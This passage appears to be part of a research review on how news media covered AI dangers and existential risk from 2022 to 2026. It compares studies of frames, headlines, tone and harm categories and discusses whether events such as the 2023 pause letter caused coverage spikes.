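| **All sentences with AI as the danger** | **70, 62** | **128, 135** |
| AI in a positive role | 56, 58 | 35, 29 |

In the main text, Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift first to particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse, and second to vague threats. Their counts suggest that vague threats contributed at least as much. Of the 58 additional danger sentences that the first annotator found, 30 were about unspecified dangers and eight were about crime and cheating. The second annotator found 73, of which 29 were about unspecified dangers and 12 were about crime and cheating. Adding jobs and specific cases to crime brings the concrete dangers to 30 for the second annotator, about the same as the 29 vague ones, but only to 18 for the first, compared with 30 vague ones.

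Existential risk contributed slightly more to the increase than crime did, rising from about 11% of the danger sentences to about 17%. However, the first annotator's increase, from 23 to 33, could easily be due to chance. The second annotator's, from 21 to 35, just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

Danger frames also became more common overall, so the share of *all* AI sentences that raised existential risk roughly doubled. The samples are small, and the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to about 3. Because the amount of AI news grew, a doubling of the share would mean roughly 15 times as many such sentences.

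At the same time, existential risk fell from about a third of the sentences that presented AI as dangerous before the launch to about a quarter after it. A reader who remembered 2022 might reasonably have felt that there was much more talk of extinction, but that the discussion of AI's dangers focused on it less.

These figures may understate how often the news mentioned existential risk, because the annotators saw each sentence without the rest of the article. For example, an article might quote a scientist on human extinction in its first paragraph and say in its fifth that "these dangers of AI worry many experts". An annotator who saw only the later sentence could not tell which dangers it meant.

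Ryazanov and colleagues also searched for the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person. Many arguments about extinction concern AGI or something beyond it. The term appeared in 15 articles before the launch and 100 after, about 1.9% of articles in each period, so discussion of AGI grew only as fast as AI news in general. This is compatible with a rise in existential warnings, since a journalist can report that AI might wipe out humanity without using the term.

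### Was it the launch?

The timing doesn't show whether ChatGPT itself caused any increase in alarm, because the pause letter and the extinction statement also fall within the six months after the launch. So does the May hearing at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged US senators to regulate AI. All of these events would have produced articles containing the word "warn". Monthly counts of danger frames would help, because an increase in December 2022 would point to the chatbot and one in late March to the letter. But Ryazanov and colleagues give only totals for the periods before and after the launch.

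The mix of websites also changed. Fox News, for example, supplied very few articles in the first half of the collection and many in the second. If the sites that started covering AI later wrote about it in more alarming terms, the average level of alarm would have risen even if no site had changed its style. The paper doesn't break down the danger frames by site, so readers can't check whether this happened.

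The baseline was also unusual. In the summer of 2022, the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had just become available for testing, and websites ran many articles about what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70. In a separate analysis of sentences that describe AI as if it were human, the researchers found that more than a fifth of those from before the launch were of this kind, compared with 6% to 9% afterwards. When there is less of this light material, everything else, including warnings, makes up a larger share of the news.

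Some of the new worries clearly trace back to chatbots. Ryazanov and colleagues mention cheating in school exams, more sophisticated email fraud, and harm to the mental health of chatbot users. The launch very likely contributed to these worries, but its contribution to the warnings about extinction is much harder to establish.

### British headlines

Roughly the same months look alarming in the British press too. For Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, the material was 671 UK headlines about AI from January to the end of May 2023. They read the headlines, grouped them into themes and counted how many fell into each:

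| Theme | Headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% |
| Explanation or information | 173 | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% |
| Experiments by journalists | 28 | 4% |
| Humour | 24 | 4% |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% |

The "negative capabilities" theme covers failures and misuse, such as ChatGPT's false claim that a mayor had been jailed for bribery, which led him to threaten to sue. This theme and the "impending danger" theme together make up almost half of the headlines. The danger theme was common across the political spectrum, and Roe and Perkins saw no difference in how right-wing and left-wing newspapers presented it.

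Roe and Perkins's "impending danger" category covers far more than catastrophe. It includes the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" and The Independent's "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'", which is mostly about a product. Only the second headline relates to extinction, and Roe and Perkins don't count such headlines separately.

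Their study also can't show a change since the launch, because it has no headlines from before ChatGPT. Its results aren't directly comparable with those of Vicsek and colleagues, who found that in the year before the launch, three American newspapers tended to be cautious about AI rather than to hype it. The countries differ, and Vicsek and colleagues coded articles, not headlines. Editors write headlines to attract attention, and a balanced article can easily have a frightening one, so headlines would probably look darker than articles even if nothing had changed.

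Coverage was still growing months after the launch. Roe and Perkins found 38 headlines in January, 133 in February and 195 in May. They don't break the themes down by month, so we can't tell whether the share about danger also grew.

Yadlin and Marciano (2024), in *Hallucinating a political future*, also found that fear of the machine was one of the main narratives in coverage of ChatGPT from around the world. They read articles from the dates in ChatGPT's first year when reporting peaked. This sample shows the kinds of story that journalists told, but it is a poor guide to how common each kind was. If frightening events caused some of the peaks, frightening articles will be overrepresented.

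### No moral panic in the Netherlands

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, a Dutch team (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the press had started a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative public debate about a supposed threat. Sociologists have described earlier panics over social media and online pornography. The team predicted that news about ChatGPT would become more frequent and more negative during 2023. They collected 2,056 articles mentioning the chatbot that newspapers and news websites published between January and October.

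They took only the sentences that named ChatGPT, machine-translated them into English, and used a language model to classify each one as positive, neutral or negative *towards ChatGPT*. An article's score was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. On a test set of 100 sentences, the model's classifications agreed well with a human coder's.

Neither prediction came true. Attention rose at first, then declined, ending slightly lower overall. The average score showed no trend, but the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones grew. Dubèl and colleagues also surveyed a panel of Dutch adults during the same months and found no sign of a panic among them either.

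This is good evidence that Dutch journalists did not turn against ChatGPT during 2023. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI news became more alarmed after the launch, because the articles start in January, a month after ChatGPT came out, and there is no earlier coverage to compare them with. The researchers also adjusted each outlet's scores to its own average, so the trends show whether coverage was becoming more or less negative but not how negative it was to begin with. Coverage that stayed very negative from January to October would produce a flat line.

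The measure also misses most of what people say about catastrophe. "Experts warn that AI could wipe out humanity" doesn't contain the word "ChatGPT", so it wouldn't affect an article's score. Journalists also may not write about ChatGPT and AI in the same way. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the ten most common roles each term played in a sentence and found that only three were shared. ChatGPT mostly appeared as a participant in a conversation.

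Dubèl and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of panic. Journalists may have learned to report on new technology more calmly. Earlier panics were often about children, who may not have been using ChatGPT much yet. Chatbots may also differ from earlier technologies, since people expected them to affect highly skilled workers more than vulnerable groups. A simpler possibility, which the Dutch data can't rule out, is that journalists were alarmed about AI in general, or about future systems, and regarded the chatbot itself as a useful product with some flaws.

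### The first 30 days

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, analyzed 14,752 articles from 14 American news outlets and magazines that contained the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". A program scored each article's tone from its positive and negative words. Paluch then compared the 30 days before and after OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT.

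Paluch found no significant change in the trend in tone after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT had made the news more negative, one might expect tone to start falling then. Of the three releases, only GPT-3 was followed by a significant decline. That decline may well have had other causes, because few people outside the field noticed GPT-3 at first, and it came out on 28 May 2020, during the pandemic and three days after the killing of George Floyd.

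The finding of no change around ChatGPT's launch is imprecise. The slope of tone changed by an estimated −0.015 standard deviations per day, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.014. Over 30 days, that interval ranges from a fall of about 1.3 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.4, relative to the earlier trend. The data are therefore compatible with tone becoming much more negative, improving moderately, or not changing.

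Comparing slopes also misses sudden shifts. If the tone of AI articles had been equally positive every day until 30 November and equally negative every day afterwards, both slopes would be zero and the comparison would show no change.

And a month was probably too short. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, online coverage of ChatGPT only really picked up in January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft built the technology into its Bing search engine and Google announced a rival chatbot. Paluch's study period had ended by then. It also ended before the pause letter and the extinction statement, so this is the only one of these studies that separates the launch from the warnings that followed.

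The average may also obscure differences between outlets with different political leanings. After ChatGPT's release, the trend in tone improved in left-leaning and centrist outlets but worsened in right-leaning ones, which supplied almost half of the articles. This finding needs confirmation because the sample had only 14 outlets, so each political group includes only a handful.

Paluch's results for the whole period, 2018 to 2024, are more precise. Tone fell by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, or roughly 0.2 over the seven years, a small decline. Hopeful words about the future became more common relative to fearful ones, mainly in centrist outlets. Both results come from straight lines fitted to all seven years, so they can't show whether anything changed when ChatGPT appeared. The search phrase also misses articles that use only "ChatGPT" or "generative AI", which may have hidden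 some of the later change.

### Why do the results differ?

Vicsek and colleagues noticed the same disagreement when they reviewed the research. They cite two studies that found more emphasis on risk after the launch, one by Roe and Perkins and the other by Ryazanov and colleagues. They also cite a 2023 preprint by Karanouh, which found that coverage was still mostly positive. These findings are compatible, because coverage can be mostly positive and still be more alarmed than it was a year earlier.

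The four studies with figures differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Country | What the researchers scored | Point of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | US, UK, India | Frames in sentences that mention AI | Six months before the launch | Share of danger frames up by a quarter |
| Roe and Perkins | UK | Headlines | None before the launch | 37% about danger, 13% positive |
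| Dubèl and colleagues | Netherlands | Sentences that name ChatGPT | Earlier months of 2023 | No trend in tone, fewer negative sentences |
| Paluch | US | Positive and negative words in whole articles | 30 days before the launch | No clear change in the trend |

The choice of measure matters a lot, as this invented sentence shows: "The company behind ChatGPT, a popular and helpful chatbot, warned that AI could end humanity." Ryazanov and colleagues would record a Warning frame, and their annotators would label the sentence as existential risk. Dubèl and colleagues' program would probably class it as positive because it praises ChatGPT. In Paluch's analysis, "popular" and "helpful" would help offset the negative words. Roe and Perkins would ignore the sentence unless it appeared in a headline.

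So a newspaper could print many more sentences like this one without changing two of the four measures. Only Ryazanov and colleagues measured danger directly both before and after the launch, so their result deserves the most weight, though they cannot say what caused it.

National differences may play some part but can't explain everything. Eight of the 18 websites in Ryazanov and colleagues' study are based in the United States, the country that Paluch studied. Existential fears also appeared in the Dutch press. João Magalhães and Rik Smit analysed AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo and the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant for an article in *Digital Journalism*.

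*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester summary of research by Magalhães and Smit, sometimes conflicts with the idea of an excited press. Magalhães and Smit argue that newspapers tended to present AI's arrival as inevitable and its consequences as uncertain, rather than simply hyping it. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of big technology companies because it left too little room for people who wanted to resist the technology altogether.

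That criticism is about how journalists framed AI and doesn't imply that they were calm about it. Comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change were common in all three newspapers. Dubèl and colleagues also looked for a moral panic in De Volkskrant, among other newspapers, and the two studies overlap for most of 2023. A newspaper can compare AI to nuclear weapons without its sentences about ChatGPT becoming more negative.

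## Did the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement cause a spike, and did it last?

The pause letter and the extinction statement almost certainly set off a burst of stories about AI catastrophe, because newspapers in many countries reported both. We don't know how big the burst was or how quickly it faded, since nobody seems to have published weekly counts of such stories for the spring and summer of 2023. Existing counts cover news about AI or ChatGPT in general, which had been climbing since January. Researchers have linked the peaks in that news to product launches and government action, not to either document.

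### How to measure a spike

Measuring a spike and how long it lasts requires four quantities: the normal level of coverage before the event (the baseline), the period after the event in which to look for an effect (the window), the number of articles above the baseline in that period (the excess), and the time the excess takes to fall to half its peak (the half-life).

Suppose a group of newspapers printed 18, 22, 19 and 21 articles about AI and extinction in the four weeks before an open letter. These invented numbers average 20, which is the baseline. The next six weeks look like this:

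| Week after the letter | Articles | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 68 | 48 |
| 3 | 44 | 24 |
| 4 | 32 | 12 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 25 | 5 |

The total excess is 174 articles. The weekly excess falls to 40, half its peak, a third of the way from week 2 to week 3, so the half-life is about nine days.

By that measure the spike was brief. But coverage settled at 25 articles a week, up from 20 before it, which could be a lasting rise or chance. A count that averages 20 typically varies by four or five from week to week even when nothing has changed. A researcher would need at least seven or eight weeks of counts on each side of the spike to tell 25 from 20 with reasonable confidence, and probably more, because news stories tend to cluster.

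Choosing the baseline is the hardest part. Suppose the four earlier weeks had 8, 14, 26 and 32 articles. The average is still 20, so the simple method gives the same excess of 174. But coverage was growing by about eight articles a week, and at that rate the newspapers would have printed about 41 articles in week 1 without the letter. The excess for that week would then be 59 instead of 80. By week 3 the projection is 58 and the real count is 44, so the letter would appear to have reduced coverage. Neither baseline is obviously right, because growth like that can't continue forever but might well have continued for another few weeks.

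### AI news was already climbing

Researchers face the same problem with the spring of 2023. The GDELT Project monitors online news around the world, and its *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* reports that articles mentioning ChatGPT first appeared on launch day and increased sharply from 4 December. The number of articles then held steady until 4 January, when it began to accelerate, eleven weeks before 22 March, the date on the pause letter.

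Charts in the Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* show coverage taking off about two months after the launch. The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school, made them with Media Cloud, a database of online news. The timing roughly fits the GDELT date, because growth that began in early January would have taken a few weeks to stand out on a chart. Six months after the launch, chatbots were getting about as much coverage as Bitcoin had in 2021, when its price peaked.

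The Tow Center also counted mentions on American television, where chatbot stories began running almost daily in early 2023. The business channel CNBC had the most mentions. Among the cable news channels, CNN and Fox News covered ChatGPT more than MSNBC. Fox often brought up Elon Musk, who supported the six-month pause but had also said that ChatGPT was in danger of becoming "woke". A count of Fox segments about Musk and ChatGPT would therefore mix fears of catastrophe with complaints about political bias.

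The media-monitoring company NewsWhip counted more articles about AI in general during the first five months of 2023 than in all of 2022 (Corzo, 2023, *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023*), so the monthly rate was at least 2.4 times as high. The extinction statement can have added almost nothing to this total, because NewsWhip published the count on 1 June, two days after the statement.

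Xian and colleagues counted their articles by topic and week and matched peaks to events. Articles about companies' technology peaked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, soon after Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft its new Bing. Articles about regulation and security peaked in the week of 7 May. Xian and colleagues suggest that the May peak might reflect a White House meeting with the heads of technology companies on 4 May.

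Xian and colleagues don't mention a peak for either the letter or the statement. This is a little surprising for the letter, because the letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Most reports about it would have named the model and turned up in the search. But they offer the February and May peaks only as examples, so there may have been a smaller one in late March.

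The topic is also too broad to show a modest rise in extinction stories. Its 4,031 articles include many on phishing, European law and the US Congress. If nearly all of them date from the year after ChatGPT's launch, the topic averages about 80 articles a week, and 20 extra articles about extinction could easily go unnoticed.

The White House meeting is also a loose match. Two committees of the European Parliament approved a draft of the EU's AI Act on 11 May, and that vote fits the week of 7 May at least as well. Researchers who look for an event near a peak will usually find one, especially in a month as busy as May 2023.

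### What about stories on extinction?

Nerlich's search for "existential risk" is still the closest thing to a count of coverage about catastrophe, but she didn't break the total down by week. Her impression from reading the coverage was that AI as an existential risk had become "a major talking point" by the end of May 2023. The British articles she quotes support that, but she didn't measure it.

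She also ran her search only nine days after the extinction statement, too early to show whether the interest lasted. By then, an adviser to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had also made the news by warning that AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Some of the articles from those nine days must be about that warning.

The Swedish opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues coded continue into the autumn. From January 2023, pieces about short-term risks such as bias and job losses accumulated quickly, while pieces about long-term risk increased only modestly. The collection has just 11 long-term pieces, so a spike would be almost impossible to see. One mathematician wrote four of them, so one author's output could be mistaken for a national trend.

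Readers of the Swedish newspaper Göteborgs-Posten were already seeing both sides of the argument about extinction a month before the pause letter. On 18 February 2023, the newspaper published an article that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and called ChatGPT a small step away from a major existential risk. Six days later, it ran an article co-written by one of the researchers and titled, in translation, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems".

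Ryazanov and colleagues' half-year totals can't date the rise in sentences about existential risk either.

Other writers describe heavy coverage without measuring it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the media as "flooded with doomsday scenarios" by June 2023 and cites a Time magazine cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) calls the extinction statement apparently the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for existential risk. Both descriptions are plausible. A Time cover is good evidence that editors thought the subject was important, but it doesn't show how many such articles newspapers were printing.

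### Separating the letter from everything else

Even with perfect weekly counts, it would be hard to say which event caused which articles. Seven events that could have prompted stories about AI risk took place within eleven weeks:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date of the pause letter |
| 29 March | The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Time for shutting down AI development |
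| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, leaves Google and warns of its dangers |
| 4 May | The White House meets the heads of technology companies |
| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies in the US Senate |
| 30 May | Extinction statement |

When the extinction statement came out, with more than 350 signatories, Goudarzi (2023) called it "yet another warning" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Hinton's departure, the White House meeting and Altman's testimony had all happened in the previous four weeks. A baseline from those weeks would already include a lot of coverage of AI dangers, which would make the statement's effect look small. A baseline from February would make the effect look too large, because the measured increase would include coverage of everything that had happened since.

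The pause letter's effect is slightly easier to isolate because fewer warnings came just before it. But GPT-4 had come out only eight days earlier, and many articles about it would have discussed its dangers anyway. Only daily article counts could separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's.

Another approach is to count the articles that mention the letter. This measures direct coverage, but it could overestimate how much extinction coverage the letter added, because a reporter who wrote about the letter might otherwise have written about some other warning. It could also underestimate the effect, because the letter may have inspired editorials and interviews that never mention it.

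It also isn't clear what should count as the letter's effect. Yudkowsky wrote his Time essay in response to the letter, to argue that a pause wasn't enough. If the essay led to more articles, the letter caused those too, in the sense that they might not exist without it, but a researcher interested in how journalists treat open letters would probably want to leave them out.

A placebo test would guard against mistaking ordinary fluctuations for an effect. The researcher picks several dozen weeks in which nobody issued a prominent warning, treats each as if it contained one, and calculates the excess in the same way. If a tenth of those weeks show an excess as large as the one after the pause letter, the case for an effect is weak. Enough such weeks might be hard to find in 2023, so the test would also need data from other years.

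It is reasonable to believe that the pause letter and the extinction statement each produced extra coverage of catastrophe for at least a few days. The data don't support claims that they transformed AI news, because the overall growth in coverage started in January and the argument about extinction was under way by February, at least in Sweden.

### After the summer of 2023

There is even less evidence on whether the attention lasted. In April 2024, the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reported that the company had "largely faded" from TV news, which suggests that the excitement of 2023 had cooled, at least on television. But mentions of OpenAI are a poor measure of extinction coverage, because most news about the company concerns its products, money and management, and a story about the risk of extinction from AI need not name it.

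The Wall Street Journal's coverage of AI risk shows no such decline. For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) collected every article in the newspaper from 2016 to 2025 that contained at least one AI term and one word related to risk. Their share of all articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, and the increase was especially steep after 2022.

Most of that is probably growth in AI news as a whole. The list of 139 risk words is built around "risk" and "uncertainty" and includes "fear" and "crisis". A risk word can appear anywhere in the article, so a report on a chipmaker with an uncertain sales forecast would count. Shen also used a program to group the articles into 18 topics and read 20 typical articles from each. In four topics, no more than three of the 20 discussed any harm from AI.

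Catastrophe hardly appears in the rest of the analysis. Shen matched the topics to the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories by comparing their vocabulary, and the "AI system safety" category, which includes loss of control, received no weight. Yet the collection includes an article headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". Such articles were evidently too few, or too similar in vocabulary to other AI news, to form their own topic.

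Shen looked for the events behind the peaks in each category. For misinformation, these included the EU's AI Act, the White House executive order on AI, and the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but not the pause letter or the extinction statement. This is weak evidence that the letter and statement had little effect on the newspaper's coverage, because Shen built the misinformation series from a single topic about elections, government policy and online platforms, which government action would naturally dominate.

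*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a "dramatic resurgence" of claims about existential risk that year, pointing in particular to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Resurgence" implies an earlier lull, and there may have been one, but two publications by people who worry about extinction don't show how often newspapers wrote about it in 2025 or during the supposed lull.

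Researchers could answer this for the period up to October 2024 with existing data. Charting the monthly share of AI articles labeled as existential risk in Allaham and colleagues' 27-country collection would show whether this coverage peaked in spring 2023 and, if so, how long it took to fall back.

### The wave of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post on X had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A similar post by the researcher Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had roughly 1 million in its first 48 hours.

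These figures cover social media, not news, and a view may only mean that someone scrolled past the post. We found no count of the news coverage, though one may well exist. We have only descriptions of it, mostly by people who disliked it.

On 14 September, all three big American broadcast networks led their evening news with AI. Writing for NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media for liberal bias, Bonilla (2026) complained in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that ABC and NBC echoed "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse", and found CBS more balanced. Four days later, Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, made a similar complaint on the Fox News website about the presenters Savannah Guthrie, David Muir and Tom Llamas. Graham has also been an editor at NewsBusters, so the two opinions are not really independent.

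Karl Bode, who writes about technology and the media, said in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that the tech industry had persuaded the press to "hyperventilate" over doomsday claims for several weeks. Bonilla also suspected a campaign that would benefit the industry, but blamed the "Elitist Media" for it. Critics with such different politics are unlikely to have invented the same wave of coverage, so we can safely say it was heavy. They are less reliable on its tone, and none of them compares its volume with 2023's.

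By the following week, news outlets were reporting on the coverage itself. WNYC Studios' *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), an episode of American public radio's media programme, was about the "feverish debate". Linehan (2026) wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, published in The Irish Times, that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

Fox News took a different position from the broadcast networks. The newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), in *Fox News*, reviewed 20 hours of the channel's programmes from the week ending 20 September and concluded that it was defending the AI industry. The newsletter is openly hostile to the channel, and 20 hours is about an eighth of a week's broadcasting. Still, counting the word "extinction" would not distinguish a presenter who mocked the warnings from one who took them seriously.

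As in 2023, other events make it hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. After Coxon's post, Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while President Trump called the fears a "hoax". Each statement gave journalists something new to report, which could have kept coverage high long after the resignation.

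Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen because many Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also considers a cascade, in which people come to believe a claim, true or not, because they keep hearing it. One weakness of the data-centre explanation is that opposition had already become the majority view by March, yet by Lichtenberg's own account the July letter didn't get a comparable political response. Chance may have mattered a good deal, such as which accounts shared Coxon's post first.

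The Tow Center's method would allow a direct comparison between the two waves. Its television figures came from an archive searchable by word and channel, so researchers could count how often "AI" appeared near "extinction" on the same channels each day in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026. The baseline for the later wave would have to predate the July letter.

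## How much AI risk news is about catastrophe rather than bias, jobs or misinformation?

Catastrophe is a small part of the news about AI's harms. In English-language coverage from 2022 to 2024, about 7% of the articles that reported a harm or risk from AI mentioned human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a similar threat. About 25% mentioned economic harms such as job losses, 18.5% mentioned deception and manipulation, and 13% mentioned bias. As a share of all AI articles, including those that reported no harm, catastrophe falls below 3%. A different list of categories would also change the catastrophe figure.

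### The 27-country study

These figures come from Allaham and colleagues, who searched GDELT's archive of online news for 41 terms, from "artificial intelligence" to "driverless car". The search returned 1,218,058 links from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only national news sites, which removed company blogs, and then only sites that the ratings service Media Bias/Fact Check places somewhere between left and right. Most of the remaining 163,314 links led to paywalls, sign-up pages or missing pages, so the researchers retrieved the text of 42,853 articles.

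OpenAI's language model GPT-4o did most of the reading. It first identified 32,439 articles that described any effect of an AI system, good or bad. It then summarised each negative effect in a sentence, which produced 47,731 statements from 16,312 articles, or nearly three per article. Finally, it assigned each statement to one category.

Two of the researchers had worked out the categories by hand on a sample of 1,060 statements. They started from a catalogue of AI risks that other researchers had compiled from government and company policies, and added existential risk, which it didn't include.

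They ended up with 12 broad categories and analysed the six that GPT-4o recognised well enough. In the table below, the first column of percentages is theirs, and the second rescales those figures to all 42,853 articles.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, fraud, election misinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, bias, copyright | 32.9% | 12.5% |
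| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loss of creativity | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

An article can mention several kinds of harm, so the first column adds up to more than 100%.

The share of articles in the existential row depends heavily on the denominator. Unrounded, it is 7.24% of the 16,312 articles about what could go wrong with AI, or about 1,180 articles. That is 3.6% of the articles that describe any effect of AI and 2.8% of the whole collection. Extinction therefore comes up in about one in 14 articles about what could go wrong with AI, but someone who reads all kinds of AI news would come across it in only about one in 36.

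Both figures may be somewhat high, because GPT-4o tended to overcount existential risk in testing. But 2.8% could also be too low as a share of AI news, because the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", and some of the 42,853 articles may have little to do with AI. Allaham and colleagues report only one figure for the whole period, so we can't tell from it whether the share rose after ChatGPT's launch.

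### Is bias really a bigger topic than extinction?

GPT-4o found bias or discrimination in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk. The statements that the two researchers coded by hand don't show the same gap:

| Harm | Statements (of 1,060) |
|---|---|
| Economic, including jobs | 140 |
| Deception and manipulation | 100 |
| Privacy | 72 |
| False or low-quality output, such as a chatbot's inventions | 54 |
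| Existential | 38 |
| Discrimination and bias | 37 |
| Political uses, such as election misinformation | 37 |
| Concentration of power | 22 |
| Environment | 18 |

Here, existential risk and bias are about equally common. Chance may explain part of the difference from the article figures, because counts of 37 and 38 could easily have been ten higher or lower in another sample. Repetition may explain more of it. Articles that mention existential risk contain an average of 1.4 statements about it. If articles about bias usually mention it only once, bias will look more common relative to existential risk when articles are counted than when statements are. Errors by the model could also contribute.

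The other comparisons are safer. Economic harms and deception come well ahead of extinction whichever way one counts.

Misinformation is harder to rank because the researchers split it into three categories: deliberate deception, political uses, and information made up by chatbots. The last is not among the six categories in the main results. Together, the three account for 191 of the 1,060 statements, more than economic harms, although some of the deception is fraud rather than misinformation in the usual sense.

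### Differences between regions

Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.0% of the articles reporting a harm in Europe and the Middle East each, compared with 6.7% in North America. Africa had the lowest share. Societal risks were the largest category in every region, ranging from 43.0% in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa. The researchers say existential risk ranked fourth in Europe and fifth elsewhere, but it ranks fifth in their own European figures, behind content safety at 11.5%.

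The figures for Europe and the Middle East mostly reflect three countries. The UK and Ireland supplied 87% of the European articles, and Israel supplied 92% of those from the Middle East. The United States supplied 43% of the whole collection. Europe's higher share is unlikely to be due to chance, but the Middle East's could be, because its 9.0% represents only about 50 articles if the usual proportion of the region's roughly 1,500 articles reported a harm.

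A higher share also doesn't mean that readers in a region saw more stories about extinction. Suppose 50% of the AI articles in one region report a harm, and 8% of those mention extinction. In another region, 20% report a harm, and 10% of those mention extinction. The second region has the higher share, but extinction appears in only 2% of all its AI articles, compared with 4% in the first.

Extinction could be at least as common in North American AI news as in the Middle East's, even though it makes up a smaller percentage of North American coverage of AI harms. Piper and Pearman estimated that an AI article in their North American newspapers had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. If negative articles are also the ones that report harms, a larger share of North American AI articles report harms, which could offset the smaller percentage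 that mention extinction.

### How categories change the answer

In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues place about 20% of US articles under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which covers both machines escaping human control and unreliable chatbots. That is nearly three times the existential share in the 27-country study, although the same researchers wrote both papers and the articles come from the same period. Most of the difference probably comes from what the category includes.

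The same category got zero in Shen's study of The Wall Street Journal, but the study's method can miss subjects too scattered to form their own topic. "Discrimination and toxicity", the category that includes bias, also got zero, and it is hard to believe that the Journal published nothing about biased AI in ten years.

So one category gives 20% in one study and nothing in another, and neither number measures catastrophe.

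The narrower "existential" category in the 27-country study, by contrast, leaves out some stories that most people would call catastrophic. The researchers give the example of a warning that AI could create financial mechanisms too complex for anyone to understand, "potentially leading to a loss of control over the financial system". They count this as a societal risk. A malfunction that kills people would come under "safety risks", part of a group of system failures that the main results leave out. That group makes up 14% of all the harms GPT-4o listed. Most are probably ordinary failures and misuses, but a few could involve mass death.

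Vague warnings, which Ryazanov and colleagues found more often after ChatGPT's launch, are hard to categorise. Allaham and colleagues told GPT-4o to label general statements that don't point to a specific consequence as "no impact", but in testing it gave that label to only about 5% of the statements the researchers had labelled that way and put the rest in other categories. A sentence such as "experts have warned about the dangers of AI" could therefore count towards almost any harm, whether or not the experts were talking about extinction.

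The existential category makes up 7.2% of articles about harm, but it leaves out some stories about financial collapse and deadly malfunctions, so the share about catastrophic risk in the broad sense may be somewhat higher. A share of 20% seems unlikely, because there would have to be nearly twice as many omitted stories as stories in the existential category.

### A smaller topic with frightening headlines

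Zhaowen Guo and a friend analysed 10,000 headlines about AI from May to November 2023. Guo gives the results in *10 Graphs about Sentiments in AI News Coverage* (2024) and the methods in *Hype or Harm* (2024). Using two topic models, which group texts by shared words or meanings, they identified "AI safety and risks" as one of eight main themes. The models missed some smaller subjects within that theme, including worries about advanced AI, so Guo and the friend used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to suggest more specific subjects and sort the headlines.

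The three largest subjects were ethics, job losses and misuse. Concerns about advanced AI were a smaller subject but made up the largest share of the headlines that a program classed as fear-inducing. Guo shows the sizes in charts and word clouds, without percentages.

Advanced AI had fewer headlines than ethics, jobs or misuse, but it had more frightening ones. So even without percentages, we can conclude that a headline about advanced AI was more likely to be frightening than one about any of the other three topics.

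Such headlines may add to the impression that the press is obsessed with extinction.

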